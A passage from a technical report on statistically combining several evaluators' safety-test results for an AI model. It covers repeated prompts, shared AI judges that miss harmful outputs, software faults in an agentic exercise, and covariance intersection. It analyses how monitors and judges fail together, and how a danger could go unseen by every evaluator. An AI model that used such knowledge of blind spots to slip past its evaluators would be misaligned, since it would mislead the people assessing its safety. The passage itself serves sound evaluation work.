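Data with no hits can't show what r is. Every output is a miss, so the results don't vary within prompts or between them, and the usual estimate becomes zero divided by zero. The best-fitting rate is zero, and at that rate every value of r fits equally well. Standard error formulas don't reveal this problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the usual interval shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. Miller's adjustment for related questions also gives a zero-width interval, because each term in it is zero.

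The analyst has to get r from another source, and the value chosen can affect whether the model passes. The next table again uses the rule that allows at most a 5% chance that the rate of dangerous behavior is above 0.5%. It assumes a flat prior for the rate and five evaluators who each ran the same 300 prompts once and saw no dangerous behavior.

| Correlation, r | Number of independent attempts that the 1,500 are worth | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.5%, using that number | The same probability from a model of individual prompts |
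|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 750 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 375 | 15% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 300 | 22% | 22% |

The last two columns differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas a test with no hits depends on the chance that every output is a miss. Kaur calls putting the reduced number of attempts into the ordinary formula a first-order heuristic, and prefers to model the variation between prompts directly. The last column does this by drawing each prompt's chance of a hit from a Beta distribution with mean θ. After k misses on a prompt, the chance that its next output is a hit is then

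θ(1 − r)/(1 − r + kr).

When r is 0.5, this chance falls from θ to θ/2, θ/3, θ/4 and θ/5 over the five outputs. Five misses on one prompt therefore count as about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 independent misses. The 300 prompts then count as about 685 attempts rather than 500, so the model passes instead of failing. This result depends on the Beta distribution describing the prompts well, which data with no hits can't confirm.

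The analyst has three reasonable ways to choose r:

- Set r to 1, which counts each prompt once however many outputs it produced. For no-hit data this is the most cautious choice, whatever the real distribution of strong and weak prompts.
- Borrow a value from a similar test that did produce hits, such as the same prompts run on the model without its safeguards. The value may not carry over, since safeguards can change which prompts work.
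- Give r a prior and average over it. Bowyer and colleagues' model for related questions does this, and its prior puts r at 0.59 in the median case, with a 90% probability of being between 0.25 and 0.95.

With that prior, the five evaluators' results give a probability of about 9% that the rate exceeds 0.5%, so the model fails. Bowyer and colleagues chose their prior to cover a broad range of question-answering tests rather than rare dangerous behaviour, so the analyst should report how the result changes with other priors.

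Both corrections apply to the five evaluators in the earlier overlap table. B only regraded A's outputs, so the five evaluated 1,200 different outputs, and they found no hits. A and C each ran the developer's 300 prompts once, so with r at 0.5 their 600 outputs count as 600/1.5 = 400 attempts. D and E used 600 prompts of their own, which brings the total to about 1,000 attempts. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% is then about 0.7%, before allowing for the judge that A, C and D shared.

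### Working from records or summaries

To correct for shared outputs, the analyst needs each output's identifier and grade, because s and t depend on which outputs were hits. To correct for shared prompts, the analyst needs the counts for each prompt and the template, if any, that it came from. Nguyen and colleagues also call for evaluators to publish records of individual attempts, to make attack success rates easier to interpret.

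Developers have seldom published this much detail. Kaur reviewed nine developers' reports and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of hits and trials for a rate of harm. None of the reports described how the trials depended on each other. For example, Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 listed 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts led to harm, but can't work out what share of the responses were harmful.

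Evaluators can still partly correct for the overlap if they know how many outputs they share but not which ones. Zeckhauser (1971), in an article also called *Combining Overlapping Information*, solved this case for averages of normally distributed measurements. Two samples of 30 and 40 with 10 measurements in common contain 60 different measurements, but if nobody can identify the shared ones, they provide only as much information as about 54.5 independent measurements. By the same formula, two samples of 200 with 100 in common are equivalent to about 267 independent measurements rather than 300.

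For hits and misses, the analyst can average over the possible numbers of shared hits. Suppose A and B know only that they have 100 outputs in common and that the overlap didn't depend on the grades. Given their reports of 6 and 8 hits, the number of shared hits is most likely 3 or 4, with a combined probability of 63%. The rate has a mean of 3.8% and a 15% probability of exceeding 5%, compared with 11% when they know that 4 of the hits were shared.

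If the evaluators publish only their posteriors, an analyst who knows their priors can recover the counts but not the overlap. Babic and colleagues suggest using their method to rule out combined estimates that no pattern of overlap could produce. For two samples of equal size with proportions p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the smaller, and leaving the prior aside, the combined estimate must lie between

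p₂/(2 − p₁) and (p₁ + p₂)/(1 + p₂).

For A's 3% and B's 4%, the limits are 2.0% and 6.7%. If they are known to share exactly 100 outputs, the range narrows to 8 to 14 hits in 300, or 2.7% to 4.7%. Publishing just the size of the overlap therefore narrows the range by more than half.

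## Correcting for shared software, judges and staff

Deleting duplicate outputs and discounting repeated prompts correct for overcounted evidence. Neither step corrects the errors that arise when evaluators share a judge that overlooks some dangerous answers, software that breaks some tasks, or staff who all learned the same attacks.

### Shared and private errors

Write evaluator i's estimate, on the log-odds scale, as

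yᵢ = μ + b + eᵢ,

where μ is the log-odds of the true rate, b is an error that every evaluator makes, and eᵢ is evaluator i's private error. Let b have variance S and each private error have variance P, with all the errors independent of one another. The average of J estimates then has variance

S + P/J.

More evaluators reduce only the second term. However many there are, the variance can't fall below S.

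An analyst who ignores b calculates the variance as (S + P)/J, which shrinks towards zero as reports accumulate, so the posterior concentrates on μ + b instead of μ. The correlation between two evaluators' errors, c = S/(S + P), determines how quickly this becomes a problem. In the next table, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, c is 0.4, and the estimates average to a rate of 1%.

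| Evaluators | 95% interval if the errors were independent | Correct 95% interval | How often the first interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% to 2.6% | 0.38% to 2.6% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.65% to 1.5% | 0.50% to 2.0% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.80% to 1.2% | 0.53% to 1.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.91% to 1.1% | 0.54% to 1.9% | 24% |

The same thing happens with counts. Suppose the true rate is 2%, but the evaluators' shared judge detects only half the hits. One evaluator typically records 3 hits in 300 attempts, and a flat prior gives a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.9%, which includes the true rate. Five evaluators together record 15 hits in 1,500 attempts, which gives a narrower interval, from 0.6% to 1.6%, that excludes the true rate.

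The concentration theorem of Blomstedt and colleagues does not solve this problem. If the judge's flaw is fixed, the reports can be independent and the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting rate, but that rate is 1%. If the analyst instead treats the judge's accuracy as unknown, the reports are no longer independent given the rate, so the theorem's first condition fails.

### The effective number of evaluators

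Let V be the total variance of one estimate, so that S = cV and P = (1 − c)V. The variance of the average becomes

V × [c + (1 − c)/J] = V × [1 + (J − 1)c]/J.

An average of N independent estimates would have variance V/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

N = J/(1 + (J − 1)c).

This is the design effect again, with evaluators in place of outputs from one prompt. When c is 0.4, five evaluators are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent ones. As J grows, N approaches 1/c, so evaluators with this correlation never count as more than 2.5 independent ones, however many there are.

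Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a way to combine distributions that allows for dependence, and found that with normally distributed errors the result is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". The formula for N is sensitive to it too. Five evaluators are worth 3.6 independent ones when c is 0.1, 2.8 when it is 0.2, and 1.1 when it is 0.9. A small, unnoticed correlation can therefore reduce the evidence by more than one evaluator's worth.

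Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on the dependent sources' precision "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each additional source to a decision maker can fall rapidly, and that even an unlimited number of sources may be worth considerably less than knowing the truth.

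The formula assumes that all the evaluators are equally precise and that every pair has the same correlation. When the correlations differ, the best weights differ too. Suppose three evaluators share a judge, with a correlation c of 0.4 between each pair, and a fourth uses its own graders and makes unrelated errors. The best weights are 37.5% for the fourth evaluator and about 21% for each of the others. Together, the four are worth 2.7 independent evaluators, which is more than any number of evaluators using the shared judge would be worth.

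Strong correlation can make a best weight negative. If one evaluator's standard deviation is 0.3 and another's is 0.5, the second gets a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 0.6. The less precise report then mostly exaggerates an error that both made, so the gap between the two reports shows the direction of that error. An analyst would need to know the correlation very accurately before using a negative weight.

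### When every evaluator finds nothing

The effective number describes an average, but a set of reports that all find nothing is harder to handle. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. Each evaluator has a 0.2 probability of overlooking the danger in a dangerous model, and none raises a false alarm about a safe one. If m is the probability that all five evaluators overlook the danger in a dangerous model, then after five clean reports the probability that the model is dangerous is m/(1 + m).

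| How the evaluators come to overlook a danger | Probability that all five do, m | Probability of danger after five clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | 0.03% |
| All together or not at all | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Common cause with probability 0.1, otherwise independently | 0.10002 | 9.1% |
| Common cause with probability 0.01, otherwise independently | 0.0103 | 1.0% |

In the third row, a common cause makes everyone overlook the danger 10% of the time. Each evaluator's total probability of overlooking it is still 0.2, so the private probability when the common cause is absent must be 1/9, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. All five then overlook the danger with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, almost all of it from the common cause. The first clean report lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 16.7%, the second to 10.0% and the third to 9.2%. Further clean reports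 barely lower it. Even if the common cause has a probability of only 1%, danger is about 30 times as likely after five clean reports as it would be if the evaluators were independent.

The correlation between evaluators' oversights isn't enough to determine the probability of danger. In the third row, any two evaluators' oversights have a correlation of 0.44, so by the formula the five are equivalent to 1.8 independent evaluators, but their clean reports provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Now suppose there is no common cause, but some dangers are harder to spot than others, and each danger's chance of being overlooked follows a Beta(0.25, 1) distribution. The average chance is still 0.2 and the correlation is still 0.44, but the probability of danger after five clean reports is 4.5% instead of 9.1%, and it would keep falling with more evaluators. To choose between these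 two estimates, the decision-maker has to know why evaluators overlook dangers.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

The best measurements of correlated errors come from AI judges, because researchers can give many judges the same items and compare their answers with the truth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 items and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

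The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five of them would be equivalent to about 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%, and differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote.

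Changing the prompts or the models' randomness made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Most of the better vote-weighting methods closed no more than 11% of the gap. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another, which is a practical reason to distrust negative weights.

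Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of 0.44 within a developer's models to 0.39 between developers. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), however, found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer. It also found higher correlation between more accurate models, so better judges may not be more independent.

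#### From sentences to dangerous outputs

An analyst shouldn't copy the figure of 2.2 into an assessment of safety tests. Many of Kohli's items divide human readers, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority views, though the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli tested classification and choices between two answers, and warns that correlations may differ for open-ended material, which includes most dangerous outputs.

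Kohli's correlation also differs statistically from c, because it describes judges grading the same items, while c describes the errors in evaluators' estimated rates. If two evaluators use different judges that each miss 20% of hits, both estimated rates fall by a fifth, whether or not the judges would miss the same outputs. Kohli's correlation matters when one judge regrades outputs the other has graded. If their errors are independent, the second judge will catch 80% of the hits the first missed, but if they miss exactly the same hits, it will catch none.

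Evidence from safety grading agrees with Kohli's, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on answers to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreaks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Part of this drop could come from the judges all favouring the same verdict, which is itself a shared error. But the humans labelled only answers that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, so the study can't show how often all the judges miss the same dangerous answer.

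Zhou and Lin (2026) measured that kind of oversight directly in *JuryProbe*, although for false statements instead of dangerous ones. They changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small open models whether each statement was correct. The correlations between the models' oversights were 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. Among the false statements that a stronger model could detect, all three small models accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers and 3.1% of those with changed names. These rates are 3 and 18 times what independence would predict, so similar correlations again had very different consequences.

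When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference text, the unanimous mistakes disappeared. On a set of scientific claims, there were no unanimous mistakes, but some correlation between the judges remained. The same approach may work for dangerous outputs if an expert first writes down what a usable answer to each request would contain, but their study doesn't test this.

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two large general-purpose models agreed closely on which answers were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A smaller model trained for safety grading agreed with them much less, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.28. The two large models may both be right or may make the same mistakes, and telling which requires correct labels.

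### Faults in the agentic joint exercise

Evaluators in the international network's third exercise shared judges and software. In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the tests and used the same two AI judges for every language, and the institutes' human annotators also graded the results. Seah and colleagues found that, depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

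The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If the institutes had relied on these judges, most of their rates of unsafe behaviour would have been too low, and averaging across languages would have left most of the error. A single correction wouldn't have worked either, because both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, and in Farsi one judge was too lenient about fraud but slightly too strict about leaks.

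The test environment for the hacking strand had faults. A keyword search of the records for the InterCode puzzles found signs of trouble with the virtual machines (the simulated computers on which the agents worked) in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle required a file from the internet that an ordinary browser could open but the virtual machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. Another puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues note that agents could still have solved the affected puzzles in other ways, so these percentages don't measure the share of failures that the faults caused. Even so, the measured success rates may be too low.

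It is less clear whether the British, European Union and Australian teams all had these faults. The wrong file name was in the puzzle's instructions, so any team using that copy would have had it. For the virtual machines, Seah and colleagues break down the results by model and puzzle, but not by institute. The three teams had agreed on a consistent basic set-up, so a common fault is plausible but not proven.

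In the network's first exercise, the institutes found their output-handling problem because their mathematics scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty code, their scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look for a problem. Evaluators who standardise their software make their results easier to compare but lose this way of detecting errors.

### Independent teams and two kinds of evidence

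Keeping evaluators apart doesn't guarantee independent errors. Software engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. To test this idea, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the project with one another.

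Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight versions failed together. If the programs had failed independently at these low rates, the chance of eight failing on the same input even once in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a billion.

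The researchers had suspected that some parts of a hard problem are difficult for most people, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Similarly, if an attack is hard to think of, several red teams that have never met may all fail to try it.

Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used students and one small program, so it can't be used to estimate the correlation between red teams' errors. But it does show that working separately is, by itself, weak evidence that teams' errors are independent.

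Someone could measure how often red teams overlook the same weaknesses by planting some in a model and recording which teams find them, much as Zhou and Lin planted errors for their judges. But this can't rule out a rare common cause. If a common cause hides 1% of weaknesses from everyone, there is about a 60% chance that it will affect none of 50 planted ones. In the earlier example, a cause that rare raised the probability of danger from 0.03% to 1.0%. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates, and they didn't think the other arguments for independence were strong enough to justify assuming it.

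Using a different kind of evidence should help more than adding another team gathering the same kind. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this for a safety system that must fail less than once in a thousand times. The evidence is a set of tests without failures and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The two are connected, because a wrong specification casts doubt on the proof and probably also on the standard the testers used to judge each result correct.

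In one reasonably plausible case, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. But Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second, entirely favourable line of evidence lowered confidence in the system. They did not say whether this happens when experts assess real systems.

An invented example shows how favourable evidence can have this effect when evaluators share a judge. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model's rate is an acceptable 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 2%. There is also a 5% chance that the judge is broken and never reports a hit. One evaluator sees no hits in 300 attempts, which lowers the probability of the 2% rate from 20% to 2.2%. Four more evaluators using the same judge then see no hits in another 1,200 attempts, and the probability rises to 11%. Even a model with the 0.2% rate would produce no hits in 1,500 attempts only about 5% of the time,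 so the more likely explanation is now a broken judge, in which case the tests provide no evidence about the rate.

### Adding method effects to a hierarchical model

The hierarchical model from earlier can include these errors. Instead of one spread between evaluators, the analyst gives each shared tool or group its own effect:

log-odds of evaluator i's measured rate = μ + uᵢ + s(i) + g(i) + t(i).

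Here uᵢ is evaluator i's own deviation, with standard deviation τ as before, and s(i), g(i) and t(i) are the effects of its software, its judge and its staff's training. Two evaluators with the same judge have the same g, while evaluators who share nothing have separate effects. Each kind of effect has a prior with its own spread, and the hits and attempts enter through the usual likelihood. The analyst can then estimate the correlations using the overlap table instead of guessing a value of c for each pair.

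The analyst can estimate a method's effect only if the evaluators' methods differed. If every evaluator used the same judge, μ and the judge's effect g appear only as the sum μ + g, so no amount of data can separate them. With unlimited evaluators and a flat prior for μ, the analyst would know the sum exactly, but the uncertainty about μ would be as wide as the prior for g. The prior for g then has to come from outside the tests.

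| What the evaluators do | What their results can show about a judge's effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses one judge | Nothing |
| Two groups use different judges on separate outputs | The difference between the groups, which may have other causes |
| Two judges grade the same outputs | The difference between the two judges |
| A judge grades outputs whose correct grades are certain | The judge's own error on outputs of that kind |

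For the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues could estimate the effects of temperature, tools, prompts and the limit on text because the teams had varied those settings. Their model had no term for which institute ran the test, so it couldn't have revealed a fault in one institute's software.

A narrow prior for the judge's effect would be hard to defend. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 outputs. Three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs, and a classifier trained for the task recognised 97%. Ignoring false alarms, if harmful outputs are rare, recognising 65% of them lowers the log-odds of the measured rate by 0.4, while recognising 6% lowers it by 2.8. That gap is several times the spread of 0.5 that the earlier examples assumed between whole evaluators. The prior also shouldn't be centred on zero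 if the judge is known to be lenient.

A judge's effect may also vary with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. Switching from the rule-based judge to ChatGPT added 1.7 to the log-odds of success for Haiku and subtracted 0.2 for Sonnet. An analyst who measured the judge's effect on an older model could apply a correction in the wrong direction, so the check should use outputs from the model being tested.

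Regrading is the most direct check when there are some hits. Suppose reliable human graders find 10 hits in a batch of 300 outputs, and the AI judge had flagged 6 of them. With a flat prior, the posterior for the share of hits that the judge flags is Beta(7, 5), which has a mean of 58% and a 95% interval from 31% to 83%. The true rate is probably somewhat less than twice the measured one, but ten hits are too few for a precise estimate.

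When no evaluator finds a hit, regrading can't show what share of hits the judge would recognise, so the graders need known examples, perhaps from a version of the model without safeguards. A judge that recognises all of 50 such examples probably recognises at least 94% of similar ones. It may do worse on unusual outputs that a new jailbreak produces.

In the earlier overlap table, human graders at B and E checked 600 of the outputs, so only the 600 from C and D depend entirely on the AI judge J. If J detects every hit, the evidence is equivalent to about 1,000 independent attempts, as before, and the probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% is about 0.7%. If J detects none, C and D contribute no evidence, and the 600 human-graded outputs, each from a different prompt, give a probability of 4.9%. The model therefore passes the 5% test however many hits J misses, though only narrowly in the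 worst case.

That conclusion depends on the human graders at B and E. If both groups had the same training and miss half the hits, and J recognises none, the 600 outputs count as only about 300 attempts. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% then rises to 22%. The table lists E's graders and their briefing as "unknown".

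## Pooling and deciding when the overlap is unknown

Correcting for shared outputs, prompts and judges requires information that a decision-maker may not have. The overlap table for the five evaluators still has an "unknown" entry, and a regulator who receives five posteriors and no lists can't fill in any of the table. The regulator can use a formula that stays cautious however much the tests overlap, or calculate the answer for several amounts of overlap and see whether the decision changes.

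### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine sensors' estimates of a moving object often can't determine how much those estimates overlap either. They usually use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it as the principled, conservative choice when correlations are unknown.

Suppose two evaluators report normal distributions for the same log-odds, with means y₁ and y₂ and variances v₁ and v₂. The analyst picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

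1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

y = v × [ωy₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)y₂/v₂],

where v is the combined variance and y the combined mean. If the evaluators' errors were independent, each report would enter at full strength, with a weight of 1. Covariance intersection makes the weights sum to one instead. With ω = ½, this has the same effect as doubling both variances and then treating the reports as independent.

For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as geometric pooling. Raising a normal density to the power ω multiplies its precision (one divided by the variance) by ω, and multiplying normal densities adds their precisions. Koliander and colleagues therefore treat it as a special case of geometric pooling.

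Evaluators A and B in the earlier log-odds example reported rates of 1.0% and 2.0%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. If they estimated the same rate, the results are:

| Method | Combined rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independent errors | 1.3% | 0.8% to 2.0% |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.5% |
| Covariance intersection, weight that minimises the variance | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.8% |

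### The guarantee and its condition

Covariance intersection guarantees that the combined variance is at least as large as the combined estimate's mean squared error, however correlated the evaluators' errors are, as long as each evaluator's reported variance is at least as large as that evaluator's own mean squared error.

The proof for a single rate is short. The combined error is a weighted average of the two evaluators' errors, with weights ωv/v₁ and (1 − ω)v/v₂. In the worst case the errors are perfectly correlated, and if the reported variances are exactly right, the mean squared error is then

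v² × [ω/√v₁ + (1 − ω)/√v₂]².

The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the squared bracket is at most ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂, which equals 1/v. The mean squared error is therefore at most v² × 1/v, or v. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, prove the same result for estimates of several quantities at once.

The condition is hard to meet. An evaluator who builds 300 prompts from a dozen templates and reports Beta(1, 301) already breaks it, because that report overstates their certainty. A shared bias breaks it for everyone. In the earlier example, a judge that misses half the hits centres every estimate on 1% when the true rate is 2%. If each evaluator reports a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the typical error is about 0.76. Covariance intersection prevents double-counting, but it can't correct a bias that every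 report omits. It would combine any number of these reports into an estimate near 1%, still with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

If only some of the reports are overconfident, a related method, covariance union, may help. It makes the combined variance large enough to cover each report's variance plus its squared distance from the combined mean. For A and B, that gives a rate of 1.5% and an interval from 0.6% to 3.9%. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) describes the method as fault tolerant because it needs only one report to have a variance large enough to cover its own error. The method doesn't help with the shared judge, because in that case none of the reports has a large enough variance.

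### Choosing the weights

Any fixed ω keeps the guarantee, but choosing the ω that gives the smallest variance is a poor idea for a single rate. Forsling and colleagues point out that the smallest variance always comes from giving the more precise report all the weight, as in the last row of the table, so the other report is ignored. If B then ran a few more tests and its estimate became slightly more precise than A's, the combined estimate would jump from A's to B's.

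When the behaviour is rare, the minimum-variance weight can also depend on the scale used. Suppose one evaluator sees no dangerous behaviour in 300 attempts and another sees it in 6 of 300, both with flat priors. The first posterior is narrower when measured as a rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points against 0.9. The second is narrower in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 against 1.3. Minimising variance would therefore mean selecting the reassuring report on the rate scale and the worrying one on the log-odds scale. Equal weights, set before anyone sees the results, avoid this problem.

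The weights also matter when reports arrive one at a time. If an analyst merges five reports in turn and uses ω = ½ at every step, the last report has a weight of a half and the first only a sixteenth, so the result depends on the order. Even with the best weight at each step, merging in sequence can still give a larger variance than combining all the reports at once. In an example with three two-dimensional estimates, Forsling and colleagues got a total variance of 8.41 from merging in sequence and 7.89 from combining all three at once. The analyst should therefore keep the original reports and pool them all at once.

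Covariance intersection is more useful when reports cover several rates and the evaluators have different strengths. Suppose one evaluator's log-odds estimate has a variance of 0.1 for English and 0.4 for Korean, the other's variances are the reverse, and each evaluator's errors in English are uncorrelated with its own errors in Korean. Either report alone estimates the average of the two languages' log-odds with a variance of 0.125. Covariance intersection with equal weights lowers this to 0.08, even if the analyst doesn't know how the two evaluators' errors are related. If the analyst knew that the evaluators' errors were independent, the combined variance would be 0.04.

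### The geometric pool as a safeguard

With five equally weighted evaluators, the geometric pool counts an output as a fifth of an output for each evaluator that graded it, so even an output that all five graded counts only once.

This means that when no evaluator finds a hit and the judges are accurate, the pool's upper bound can be too high but not too low, however much the tests overlap. For example, five evaluators with 300 attempts each pool to Beta(1, 301), which counts only 300 attempts, and together they must have graded at least 300 different outputs.

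The safeguard is weaker when there are hits. It still limits how much evidence the pool implies, but the pool may centre on the wrong rate. In the earlier case of two evaluators who each report 4%, the pool stays centred on 4% even if the correct answer is 2.0% or 7.7%.

Lubold and Taylor (2019), in *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs*, show that this weakness is unavoidable under a strict standard, which requires the pool's region for every probability, such as 95%, to contain the correct distribution's region for that probability. No formula can guarantee this from the reports alone, because the two distributions would need the same peak, and the position of the correct peak depends on the evidence the evaluators share.

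They do prove a weaker guarantee for both the geometric and linear pools. Above some probability level, a region that holds a given probability under the pool holds at least that much under the correct distribution. That level is about 66% in one of their examples with two normal distributions, but the definition allows it to exceed 95%, and then the guarantee does not apply to a 95% bound. The proof also assumes that each evaluator's private evidence makes extreme values in both directions very unlikely. A test with no hits does not meet this assumption, because it does not rule out extremely low log-odds, so conclusions from five clean reports should rest on the argument from counting outputs.

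### What the caution costs

The main objection to covariance intersection is that it discards independent evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) calls its estimates pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. If the five evaluators graded 1,500 separate outputs, the geometric pool uses the equivalent of only 300.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. Any formula that gave a smaller variance would be wrong for some correlation that the analyst can't exclude. The result doesn't necessarily hold for three or more estimates.

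Evaluators usually know something about the correlation, however, and Forsling and colleagues recommend less cautious methods in that case. One is to set an upper limit on the correlation. If two equally precise estimates have variance V and a correlation of at most 0.4, the variance of their average is at most 0.7V, whereas covariance intersection would give V.

Another method is split covariance intersection, which divides each report into a part known to be independent and a part that might overlap, and allows for overlap only in the second part. Suppose each of the five evaluators can show that nobody else has seen 200 of its 300 outputs, but doesn't know whether anyone has seen the other 100. The independent parts are added, giving 1,000 outputs, and the doubtful parts are averaged, giving 100 more. With no hits, the posterior is Beta(1, 1101), which gives a 0.4% probability that the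 rate exceeds 0.5%. The ordinary geometric pool gives 22%. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to not knowing the correlation, and gives it as a reason to measure the correlation.

### The five evaluators at the 0.5% limit

The geometric pool gives the estimate for worst-case overlap, but a decision-maker will usually want to see the other cases too. The table assumes that all five evaluators found no hits, the prior is flat, and their 1,500 attempts are equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones.

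| What the evidence is worth | 95% upper bound on the rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 750 attempts | 0.40% | 2.3% |
| 500 attempts | 0.60% | 8.1% |
| 300 attempts | 0.99% | 22% |
| Any number, if there is a 10% chance that a common cause hides a danger from every evaluator | Above 0.5% | At least 9.1% |

Under the rule that accepts at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the model passes in the first two rows and fails in the next two. The result changes at an overlap of 597 attempts, so the analyst needs only good evidence of whether the true overlap is above or below 597, not a precise figure.

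The last row uses the earlier result for five clean reports, with "danger" now meaning a rate above the limit. If the decision-maker starts at 50% and a common cause would hide a danger from every evaluator with probability q, the probability of danger can't fall below q/(1 + q). Even after a million clean attempts, the model can pass the 5% rule only if q is below about 5.3%.

The prior matters much more in that row than in the others. A flat prior puts 99.5% of its probability on rates above 0.5%. This does little harm when the tests can detect danger, because hundreds of clean attempts outweigh it. But if the tests might be blind, no number of clean attempts can fully outweigh the prior, and a flat one would make even a small chance of blindness look alarming. The decision-maker therefore has to supply a considered prior. Someone who starts with a 20% probability of danger instead of 50%,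 perhaps because similar models have been safe, could accept a q of up to about 21%.

A decision-maker who can't settle on one row can average over several, but should average the probabilities, not the numbers of attempts. Suppose that, after seeing the reports, they consider the first four rows equally likely. The average probability of exceeding the limit is 8.2%, so the model fails. The average number of attempts is about 760, which would give a probability of 2.2%, and the model would pass. The second calculation is wrong because the high counts in the favourable rows offset the low count in the bad one, which understates the risk.

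### The costs of the two mistakes

The 5% rule reflects a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that the rate is above the limit. Clearing the model is a mistake with probability p, and holding it back is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If wrongly clearing it costs R times as much as wrongly holding it back, clearing has the lower expected cost when

p < 1/(1 + R).

The 5% rule is therefore right when R is 19. With other costs, the same five reports can lead to a different decision:

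| Cost of wrongly clearing, compared with wrongly holding back | Clear the model if p is below | Attempts the clean results must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 138 |
| 4 times | 20% | 321 |
| 19 times | 5% | 597 |
| 99 times | 1% | 918 |

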